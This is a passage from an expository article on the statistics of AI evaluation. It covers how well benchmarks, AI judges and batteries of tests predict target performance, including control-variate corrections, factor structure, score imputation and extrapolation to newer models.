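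A more practical check is to compare effects on the proxy and the target across many past experiments. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how a team at Meta did this for missed payments, which take more than 60 days to become known. The team had a machine-learning model that predicted them immediately, but its predictions for individual cases were too noisy to pass the team's checks. Across 27 comparisons, however, the estimated effects on the predictions explained 82% of the variance in the effects on actual payments, and had the same direction in 23. (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.) The team now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps, but waits for the actual payments when it needs to know by how much. AI developers could compare benchmarks with targets in the same way if they measured both for each past change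 in training.

### Combining a score with direct measurements

A score that is far from sufficient can still reduce the number of expensive measurements. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model gives patients acceptable advice. Experts grade 200 randomly chosen conversations and approve 70%. An automatic check approves 78% of the same conversations and 80% of 10,000 others. The check is too lenient, but its results suggest that the experts' sample was slightly harder than usual. The hospital can correct for this with

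$$\text{estimate} = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar x_N - \bar x_n),$$

where ȳ<sub>n</sub> is the experts' approval rate, x̄<sub>n</sub> is the check's rate on the same n conversations, and x̄<sub>N</sub> is its rate on the N others. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 70 + 0.8 × (80 − 78), or 71.6%. The leniency cancels out because it affects both of the check's averages.

When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the slope of the line that predicts the experts' grade from the check's. The estimate then has 1 − ρ² of the variance it would have from the experts' grades alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two grades. The hospital can therefore reach the same precision with as little as a fraction 1 − ρ² of the expert grades it would otherwise need.

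| Correlation ρ | Largest saving factor | Expert grades needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.65 | 1.7 | 578 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can do better when both grades are binary (right or wrong) and the method uses no other information about the individual cases. The correlation here is across one model's conversations, whereas most correlations in benchmark research are across models. A benchmark may rank models well without helping to identify which patients will get bad advice. The same formula also applies across models when someone measures a few of them directly to estimate the whole group's average target result.

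Dorner and colleagues also show that AI judges are of limited help in grading models better than themselves. If a judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of direct measurements.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with the true grades 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all the model's wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the saving factor is 1.8. High agreement doesn't guarantee even that saving. A judge that approved a random 90% of answers would save nothing, even though it would have the right average and agree with the true grades 82% of the time.

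Savings can be larger if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes a quarter as many, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. This may happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU and MT-Bench, and found that judges giving right-or-wrong grades could save more than a factor of two only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for the best models.

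These methods also require the directly measured cases to be typical of the rest, or to be weighted to make up for the difference. Darmon and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts classified 31.9% of the accounts they reviewed as scams, but those accounts came from a queue that contained far too many suspicious ones. Weighting the accounts to represent the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%, but the weights were too unstable to make that figure reliable. A cheaper form of human review gave an estimate of 13.9%, which fell only to 10.7% when corrected with the experts' unweighted results. Meta rejected this cheaper review, along with two AI classifiers.

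## Predicting a target from several benchmarks

A group of benchmarks used together is called a battery. Leaderboards often average a battery's scores into one index, and a developer can also fit a formula that predicts a target from the scores. Combining scores reduces some of the errors in the worked example but does not affect others.

### What averaging removes

Take k benchmarks like the one in the example. Each gets 0.70 of its variance from the shared factor G, and the other 0.30 (benchmark-specific skill and measurement error) is unrelated from one benchmark to the next. Their average keeps all the variance from G but only 1/k of the rest. The share of its variance that comes from G is therefore

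$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

where r is the correlation between any two of the benchmarks, here 0.70. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to work out how much more reliable a longer test would be. The target gets 0.60 of its variance from G, so the risk is 1 minus 0.60 times this share.

| Benchmarks averaged | Share of variance from G | Risk | Random pairs in the right order |
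|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 77% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 78% |

Five benchmarks achieve about three quarters of the possible reduction in risk. Adding more cannot bring the risk below 0.40, of which 0.25 comes from the target-specific ability that no benchmark measures and 0.15 from irreducible noise.

Five different benchmarks predict the target much better than one benchmark with five times as many questions. Adding questions reduces only measurement error, so the longer benchmark has a risk of 0.54.

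The formula underestimates the risk if the benchmarks share something that the target doesn't need. Suppose all five are multiple-choice tests, and half of each one's benchmark-specific variance comes from a general skill at that format. This skill doesn't average out, so the risk with five benchmarks is 0.50, and it can't fall below 0.475 however many more of them one adds. The correlation between benchmarks would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, which would make the battery look more reliable even though it predicts the target less well.

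Equal weights can also make the prediction worse. Averaging the original benchmark with a poor one that gets only 0.20 of its variance from G raises the risk from 0.58 to 0.64. The best weights would lower it slightly, to 0.57, but they have to be estimated from data.

### Covering what the target needs

To predict everything predictable about a target, a battery has to cover the right combination of abilities. Write f for the list of all the factors, λ<sub>j</sub> for the loadings of benchmark j on them, and β for the loadings of the target:

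$$X_j = \lambda_j \cdot f + e_j, \qquad Y = \beta \cdot f + N.$$

Suppose some weights w<sub>j</sub> make the benchmarks' loadings add up to the target's, so that Σw<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>j</sub> = β. Then

$$\sum_j w_j X_j = \beta \cdot f + \sum_j w_j e_j,$$

which is the predictable part of the target plus errors that longer tests, or more benchmarks with the same loadings, can average away. In mathematical terms, the target's loadings must lie in the span of the battery's loadings. If they don't, part of β is perpendicular to everything the battery measures. With uncorrelated factors of variance 1, the risk can't fall below the squared length of that part plus the variance of N. In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.15.

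A benchmark that predicts the target poorly by itself can therefore still be the best one to add. Suppose a sixth benchmark gets 0.10 of its variance from G and 0.40 from the target-specific ability. Its correlation with the target is 0.56, compared with 0.65 for each of the original five. Adding it lowers the risk from 0.45 to 0.32, while adding another benchmark of the original kind would lower it to 0.44.

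The condition also explains the problem with the multiple-choice tests. They all measure G and format skill in the same proportions, so no weighting can separate the two. Adding a test of format skill alone would help, even though the target doesn't require that skill, because one could use it to subtract the effect of that skill from the other scores.

This kind of subtraction works badly when two benchmarks have nearly the same loadings. Using the small difference between them requires large weights of opposite sign, which magnify the errors.

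### Guarantees for tasks that nobody has run

In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues turn these ideas into guarantees about unseen tasks. They assume that a model's score on a task is the dot product of two lists of r numbers, one for the model's capabilities and one for the task's requirements, plus noise. They prove that a benchmark with fewer than r tasks can't give any useful guarantee, because some combination of capabilities has no effect on the benchmark's scores, and an unseen task might depend on that combination.

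This result describes the worst case. In the worked example, which has two factors, a single benchmark still explains 42% of the variance in the target, but it can't support a guarantee about every possible task.

When there are enough tasks, Karuturi and colleagues give a prediction interval whose width grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{\sigma_{\min}(V_B)}.$$

Here σ is the noise in each score, k is the number of tasks in the benchmark, and V<sub>B</sub> is the table of their requirements. The errors in the k scores, treated as a vector, have a length of about σ√k. Working back from scores to capabilities can multiply that length by up to 1/σ<sub>min</sub>, where σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest singular value of V<sub>B</sub> and measures how well the tasks cover their least-covered capability. Two tasks with completely different requirements have a σ<sub>min</sub> of 1. If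 their requirements point in directions only 10 degrees apart, σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.12 and the interval is about eight times as wide.

In results for 157 language models on 86 tasks, Karuturi and colleagues found an effective r of 8. Choosing tasks for their coverage made the intervals half as wide as choosing them at random did. Intervals designed to contain the true result 95% of the time came within 0.8 percentage points of that rate. But the guarantee is an "oracle" result, meaning it assumes the tasks' requirements are known. For a new kind of work, one would first have to estimate those requirements by testing some models on it.

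Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, separates what a battery measures imprecisely from what it doesn't measure at all. The theory treats a model's capabilities as a shape and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. If two models get the same scores on m benchmarks, their shapes can still differ by at most

$$\varepsilon + C R\, m^{-1/(d-1)}$$

in the directions that the battery covers, and by up to 2R in the others. R is the distance of the most unusual model from the average, ε allows for measurement error, d is the number of independent directions the battery covers, and C depends only weakly on m. To halve the second term takes four times as many benchmarks if d is 3 and sixteen times as many if d is 5. None of them reduces the 2R unless they cover a new direction.

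These requirements are far more demanding than those of the factor model, where d error-free benchmarks with different loadings would reveal d factors exactly. The factor model requires less because d numbers fully specify a position on d factors, whereas a shape can have endless fine detail. Whether shapes or factors better describe language models is an empirical question, but factor models predict scores well enough that the pessimistic rate may not apply.

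The numbers Wang derives from the theory are not informative. For a battery of 12 benchmarks, the formula allows a hidden difference of up to 27.6 standardised units between two models. But all the models lie within 7.3 units of the average, so no two can be more than 14.6 apart, and a limit of 27.6 rules nothing out. The same is true for the two other leaderboards in the paper. The claim that this blind spot is 52 to 127 times as large as statistical noise is based on these figures.

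Wang ran a simpler and more convincing test, splitting the 12 benchmarks at random into two halves 500 times and comparing how each half ranked the top 50% of models. The two halves had different top models in 92% of the splits, and on average about three of the top five differed. Measurement error must account for some of this disagreement, and rankings from all 12 benchmarks would be more stable than rankings from six. Even so, the model with the best average on six benchmarks will probably not have the best average on a different six.

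Wang also chose benchmarks one at a time to cover as much of the variance as possible, and seven of the 12 covered 90% of it. Two benchmarks chosen this way preserved the full battery's ranking of models much better than random pairs did (a Kendall's τ of 0.71, against 0.53), but with seven benchmarks this method did no better than random selection.

### Filling in missing scores

Developers report different benchmarks for different models, so any large table of results is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and had only 2,604 results, or 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, first puts percentage scores on a scale that spreads out results near 0 and 100. It then predicts each missing score as

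$$\text{overall average} + \text{model offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + u_m \cdot v_b,$$

where u<sub>m</sub> is two numbers describing the model and v<sub>b</sub> is two numbers describing the benchmark. The offsets allow for strong models and easy benchmarks. The last term allows a model to be better at some kinds of test than its average suggests.

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and the other models' results. The median error was 4.6 points, but some predictions missed by much more. If the errors followed a bell curve, that median would correspond to a root-mean-square error of 6.9 points, and the large misses make the true figure higher.

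They also checked whether the filled-in scores ranked pairs of models correctly on each benchmark. The order was correct for 83.8% of all pairs and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least 5 points. Many of these comparisons were easier than predicting both scores, because only one score in the pair was missing.

Choosing the right five benchmarks brought the median error down to 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, most of which test difficult reasoning or academic knowledge. This figure somewhat understates the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table they measured the error on, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. A typical model has about 31 scores in the table, so up to a sixth of its counted predictions were scores already known.

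GPT-5.5 predicted scores about as accurately as BenchPress when it was given the results of five similar models without any names. Its median error was 4.7 points, and this fell to 3.5 when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks. Either the names carry information about a model that its other scores don't, or GPT-5.5 had memorized some of the published results.

### Sixteen questions and 112 tasks

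Krumdick and colleagues worked with individual questions, giving 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their table therefore had no gaps and no differences in how developers ran the tests. They fitted their prediction method on 55 models and tested it on the other 10, repeating this with 20 random splits.

The method describes each model by a general ability and two further abilities, and estimates how much each question depends on them. After each answer from a new model, it picks the next question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions for the target tasks. Its predictions of the new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks had a mean absolute error of less than 7 points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128.

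Part of that error comes from noise in the target, because Krumdick and colleagues measured each task's accuracy on only 128 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, this measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If errors follow bell curves, a measured error of 7 points corresponds to an error of about 6.2 points against the model's true accuracy.

A version of the method that models only one ability was about as accurate as the full version with up to 32 questions, when all its questions were chosen in advance. With so few answers, there is little to gain from estimating a model's particular strengths. At 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each task was more accurate than either version. Questions also vary greatly in how many tokens they use, and choosing those that gave the most information per token cut the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens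 to 22,000.

Predicting performance on the 112 tasks was easier than it may sound. The 55 models used for fitting had already taken all of them, so their results provided information about what each task required. Many of the tasks were also single subjects of one exam, MMLU, so a new model's answers on one subject could be used to predict its performance on another. Most of the tasks were short and had clear right answers, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. The result is therefore weak evidence about long pieces of work.

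### Predicting agents from cheap questions

Savings would matter most for agent benchmarks. A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs nearly $600, or about $1.19 per task, while most questions on ordinary benchmarks cost about a cent. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, each from its own set of 100 questions chosen from 19 cheap benchmarks.

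They chose some questions only because models' results on them rose or fell with the target scores. Other questions also had to reflect the main patterns in the whole pool of results. They condensed each model's answers to a few numbers and fitted a regression on those. Because they had only 14 models, they left out one at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the target score of the model they had left out.

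| Target | Mean absolute error (points) | Correlation with true scores | Lowest possible error as a share of the target's standard deviation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research and tools) | 5.77 | 0.78 | 63% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 0.61 | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.80 | 60% | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for bugs) | 5.12 | 0.78 | 63% | 90% |

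Whether the average error of 3.8 points is small depends on how much the models differ. The fourth column shows √(1 − r²), the lowest possible root-mean-square error for predictions with a correlation of r, as a percentage of the target's standard deviation. Guessing the average for every model would give an error of about 100%.

The smallest error in points, 2.09 on SWE-bench Verified, is therefore the least impressive result. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, it implies that the 14 models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, so guessing the average would have missed by no more than about 2.6 points. On GAIA, the formula's error was nearly three times as large, but it improved more on guessing, which could have missed by as much as 9.2 points.

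Fourteen models are enough to show that scores on the cheap questions help somewhat in predicting agent performance, but too few to show how much. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.47 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.80, and 0.12 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.61. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because several of the 14 models are closely related, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

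With only 13 models, it is also easy to find patterns that aren't there. The 19 benchmarks contain nearly 60,000 questions. If none of them were related to the target, roughly 60 would still have a correlation of 0.8 or more with it, positive or negative. Leaving out a model protects the accuracy figures against this, but not conclusions about which skills an agent needs. To predict SWE-bench Verified, which contains no images, the method picked 100 questions, 63 of them from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that those questions separate the best models most sharply, but the method could have picked many of them by chance.

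Standard regression methods failed more visibly. The lasso, which picks questions and fits their weights in a single step, perfectly reproduced the SWE-bench Verified scores of all 14 models. But when it predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ones.

Song and colleagues also tried to make the formula less sensitive to noise in the target. They resampled each agent benchmark's tasks many times to get slightly different versions of every model's score, then fitted the formula to all of them. This technique, called the bootstrap, lowered the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 points and improved the results on all four targets. The rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.39 to 0.67.

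It isn't clear why this worked. A least-squares fit to many noisy copies of a score is the same as a fit to their average, which is almost exactly the original score, so the copies can't remove any noise. They may have helped by changing how strongly the method penalises large weights. With 14 models, part of the gain could also be luck.

Using more questions reduced the average error only modestly, from 4.02 points with 25 questions to 3.30 with 400. With 500, it rose to 3.44.

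### One factor or several?

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of practical work measure anything that academic tests don't, and two standard methods gave different results. Zhu had set the hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before looking at the data.

The structural method counts factors. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the 12 benchmarks it accounts for. An eigenvalue of 1 equals the variation in a single benchmark. Random data can also appear to contain factors, so parallel analysis keeps only those with larger eigenvalues than random data of the same size would usually produce. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, while the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is one factor, and the four benchmarks of practical work don't form a separate group.

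The predictive method tests whether more factors help. Zhu used 96 model configurations to predict each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, and measured the error on configurations left out of the fitting.

| Used for prediction | R² | Root-mean-square error (standard deviations of the target) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| First of three factors | 0.11 | 0.95 |
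| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Predicting from three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). For a target with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error would fall from 4.7 points to 4.3. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and a banking test, but not for τ²-Bench, a test of agents that use tools to serve customers. The error fell by 0.048 on average for the eight other benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't limited to practical work.

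The two results are compatible because a factor can be too weak to distinguish from chance among 96 configurations and still improve predictions a little. The gain doesn't prove that there are several abilities. Even if there were only one, some benchmarks would measure it better than others, and a regression on three factors can give those benchmarks more weight, which a plain average can't.

Both linear methods that Zhu tried predicted all four targets better with three factors than with the plain average. Both methods built from decision trees did better with the plain average, and three factors roughly doubled the mean squared error of one of them, random forests. Decision trees divide models into groups at cut-off points, and they need many examples to follow a smooth trend in three variables at once. The linear methods are the better guide here because they were more accurate, but a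 developer who used trees would have concluded that extra factors make predictions worse.

The first factor did very poorly on its own, which is a reason to be cautious about factor scores. Its direction, Zhu notes, is only weakly determined in data like these and can shift slightly from one computer to another, a problem that a plain average doesn't have.

Much of the variance that the benchmarks share tracks release date. When Zhu removed the trend with release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the threshold of 15 set in advance, and its confidence interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Buyers usually choose among models released at about the same time, and the R² of 0.8 overstates how well the benchmarks predict the target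 among such models. The benchmarks explain roughly 63% of the variance that release date and size leave unexplained.

### Why the number of factors varies

Other studies disagree about how many dimensions benchmark scores have. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors, and *From Benchmarks to Skills*, which reports eight.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Dimensions |
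|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Best fit, with a penalty for complexity | 4 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Lowest error on hidden scores | 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Parallel analysis | Up to 3 |
| Wang, all models | 295 | 12 | Participation ratio | 2.1 |
| Wang, better half | 148 | 12 | Participation ratio | 4.8 |
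| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and share of variance | 8 |
| Karuturi and colleagues | 157 | 86 | Effective rank | 8 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the rules for choosing the number of factors use different criteria. Parallel analysis keeps factors that stand out from chance, so it tends to keep more when there are more models. A rule based on prediction keeps a factor only if it improves predictions more than the errors in estimating it worsen them, which is harder to achieve when three quarters of the table is empty. BenchPress also gives each model an offset for its average level before adding its two dimensions, so it describes each model with three numbers.

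The participation ratio doesn't count abilities at all. It is the square of the number of benchmarks divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, it works out as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r^2}.$$

Twelve benchmarks like the one in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.70, have a participation ratio of 1.9 although they share only one factor. Among models of similar general ability, with the variance of G halved, the correlation falls to 0.54 and the ratio rises to 2.9, even though there is still only one factor. Measurement error also raises the ratio, and 12 benchmarks of pure noise would have a ratio of 12. The higher ratio Wang found for better models may therefore reflect real differences in their strengths, or only that their scores are closer together.

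The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a set of benchmarks can reveal an ability only if some of them require it. When Wang used 31 benchmarks of coding, mathematics, writing, images and agents, the ratio rose to 7.1.

The size of the error from using a single index is a better guide to whether to trust it than the number of factors. On Zhu's data, using a single index loses less than half a point of accuracy for a target with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is small enough for a rough comparison of many models. An index is less reliable for choosing between two close competitors, because one model's specific strength can easily outweigh the other's small lead in the average. All these studies also count dimensions only among existing tests, so even a battery with exactly one factor could miss an ability that a new job requires, and detecting that gap takes some results from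 the job itself.

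## When the set of models changes

A company choosing a model usually compares a handful of leading ones. Most published correlations come from sets in which some models are far weaker than others. A benchmark can predict well across such a set and still help little in choosing among the leading models.

### A narrower range of models

Suppose a benchmark and a target have a correlation of 0.90 across all models, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors of the best straight-line prediction then have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.81), or 4.4 points.

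Now keep only models with similar benchmark scores, so that the scores spread k times as widely as before. If the line and the size of its errors stay the same, the variance that the score explains shrinks from r² to k²r², while the unexplained variance remains 1 − r². The new correlation is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k^2r^2 + 1 - r^2}}.$$

With k = 0.3, this is 0.27/√(0.073 + 0.19), or about 0.53.

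| Spread of scores compared with all models | Correlation | Typical error when guessing the average (points) | Typical error with the benchmark (points) | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 56% |

The benchmark is as good as before, but the comparisons are harder. If errors follow a bell curve, a model that leads another by 20 points on the benchmark is almost certainly better on the target, while a model that leads by 3 points has a 67% chance of being better. These probabilities are the same in every row of the table. A varied set contains many pairs 20 points apart, but a set of leading models contains few or none. A study's typical error in points is therefore more useful to a buyer than its correlation, because it carries over better to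 a narrower set.

The typical error carries over to a narrower set of models only if the buyer narrows the set by benchmark score. Buyers often use other criteria, such as considering only the newest flagship models, which makes the scores less reliable and flattens the line that best predicts the target from the benchmark. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 because a shared factor accounts for 90% of the variance in each score. If that factor's standard deviation among the flagship models is only 30% of its value in the original set, the correlation falls to 0.45. A 4-point lead on the benchmark then predicts a 1.8-point lead on the target, instead of the 3.6 points the old line would predict.

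The bounds on excess risk are also averages over a model population, so the average loss can be small even when the loss among the best models is large.

Some correlations between benchmarks change sign when the set of models changes. Narrowing the range by score can't turn a positive correlation negative, so it can't explain these cases. *BenchScope* (2026) compares MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The rank correlation between them was about 0.5 across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

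Size is probably not the main reason, because the correlation was still 0.32 after controlling for size across 3,502 models. The 111 models seem to come from a smaller set of 188 models with detailed public results, and the correlation in that set was −0.64. General ability raises both scores, but if the models in a set have similar general ability, a trade-off between two skills can outweigh that effect. This could happen if some developers trained heavily on mathematics at the expense of other skills.

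### Models better than any seen before

New models are often better than all earlier ones, so a prediction rule fitted to the earlier models has to extrapolate. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. It uses 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models.

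One experiment fitted the methods on a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. The other fitted the methods on the worst half of the models and tested them on the best 30%. The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods.

| Method | Tested on similar models | Tested on better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
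| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The plain average in the first row uses no information about other models. On similar models, the regression on random questions reduced the plain average's error by an average of 37% and did better than most methods that choose their questions carefully. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best helped only a little more. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how a few answers relate to the whole score.

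The same regression had about three times the error of the plain average on better models. Regression to the mean is probably one reason, because the regression pulls a stronger model's predicted score towards the average of the weaker models used to fit it. If those models average 50% and the short test has a reliability of 0.6 among them, then for a new model that gets 80% on both the short test and the whole benchmark, the regression predicts a whole-benchmark score of 50 + 0.6 × 30, or 68%.

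More questions should weaken the pull, but the regression was still off by 11.1 points with 200 questions. It may also have given most weight to questions that separate weak models from one another but that strong models all answer correctly.

Item response theory, which includes Rasch's model, did much better, perhaps because its ability scale continues beyond the best of the old models. Only AIPW still beat the plain average. It works like the correction that combined a hospital's expert grades with an automatic check. AIPW predicts a new model's answer to every question from the old models' answers, but uses the predictions only to adjust for the 50 questions being easier or harder than the rest. If the predictions are poor, it does little better than the plain average, but it doesn't fail as the regression did. On better models, AIPW reduced the error by 12.6% with 50 questions and only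 2.3% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also write that no method beats a plain average of twice as many questions. Their results support this for better models, where averaging 100 questions gave an error of 3.1 points. But their averages contradict it for similar models, where the regression reached an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, while averaging 100 gave 3.3.

The second experiment is a harsher test than most real releases because it leaves out the models between the worst half and the best 30%, whereas a new model is often only slightly better than the previous leader. But a new model can be hard to predict without being better, since most of the methods also made larger errors on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was unlike that of the old ones. The published errors of BenchPress and PACE mostly come from models within the range of the others, so they may understate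 the error for a new leader.

### Benchmarks chosen before the models existed

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies which few benchmarks to run so that a linear formula can predict a model's other scores. It recommends a method called facility location, which adds one benchmark at a time, aiming for every benchmark in the collection to correlate strongly with at least one of those chosen. Smola used older models to choose five benchmarks and fit the formula, then predicted the other scores of models released later.

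| Collection | Older models | Newer models | R² on newer models | R² with a random split of the same models | R² on newer models, measured against their own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite (language tests) | 30 | 61 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tests) | 263 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 cut-off | 119 | 158 | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.96 |

The chosen benchmarks remained good predictors over time, as measured by the usual R². On HELM Lite, they also did much better than five random benchmarks, which had an R² of 0.38.

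However, this R² compares the formula's errors with those from guessing the older models' average every time. When new models are much better, that guess is far off, so predicting the general improvement is enough to raise the formula's R². Suppose the new models average 2 standard deviations above the old ones and have a standard deviation of 0.5 among themselves, and the predictions typically miss by 0.6. R² is then 1 − 0.36/4.25, or 0.92, when measured against the old average, but 1 − 0.36/0.25, or −0.44, when measured against the new models' own average.

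The last column of the table uses this stricter comparison. On HELM Lite, the new models were much harder to predict than a random selection, for which the stricter R² was about 0.68. On Epoch AI's collection, none of the methods Smola tried got above zero. A negative value means that a buyer couldn't rely on the predicted scores, but the formula may still have ranked the new models correctly, because predictions that are too low by the same amount for every model would also produce a negative value.

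Predictions also tended to be worse for unfamiliar families of models. When Smola left out one developer's text-embedding models at a time, R² averaged 0.62, compared with 0.77 when models were left out at random. For individual developers, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. But leaving out whole families made little difference on MMLU subjects. Each comparison of older and newer models uses a single split, and Smola leaves open how quickly a selection becomes less predictive as new models appear.

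### Practice for the test

Developers also change how they train models, which can change the relation between a benchmark and its target. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies one such change. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of a test's subject or format during training, without necessarily using its questions. For example, a developer might, without cheating, add question-and-answer exercises to the training data or choose the data that give the best benchmark results in trials.

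Researchers tested 56 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

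Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had practised more. Giving the exercises only to older models raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The second experiment changed the format of ARC Challenge and of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both tests normally check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation.

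If each benchmark point normally predicts 0.65 points on the target, and the practice adds 7 benchmark points without helping with the target, the prediction will be about 4.6 points too high. The benchmark then fails Prentice's criterion for this change in training.

Practice also distorts comparisons, because some developers give their models more of it than others do. Before the exercises, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat the Llama 2 and Pythia models on both benchmarks, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After the exercises, all three families had about the same accuracy for a given amount of training computation.

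The newer models' lead may still have reflected useful ability, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU it came mostly from skill at multiple choice, which few jobs need. But practice on mathematics problems may well teach a model mathematics that a target task requires. The GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up with little extra training, but it doesn't show that the newer models' ability wasn't real.

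### The same preparation for every model

If unequal practice distorts comparisons, one remedy is to give every model the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then tested it on that benchmark's other questions.

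| | Models as released | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order on two benchmarks | 76% | 88% |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance in the first principal component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance in the first principal component, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

The rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After preparation, a single number accounts for most of the differences between models. That number is the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

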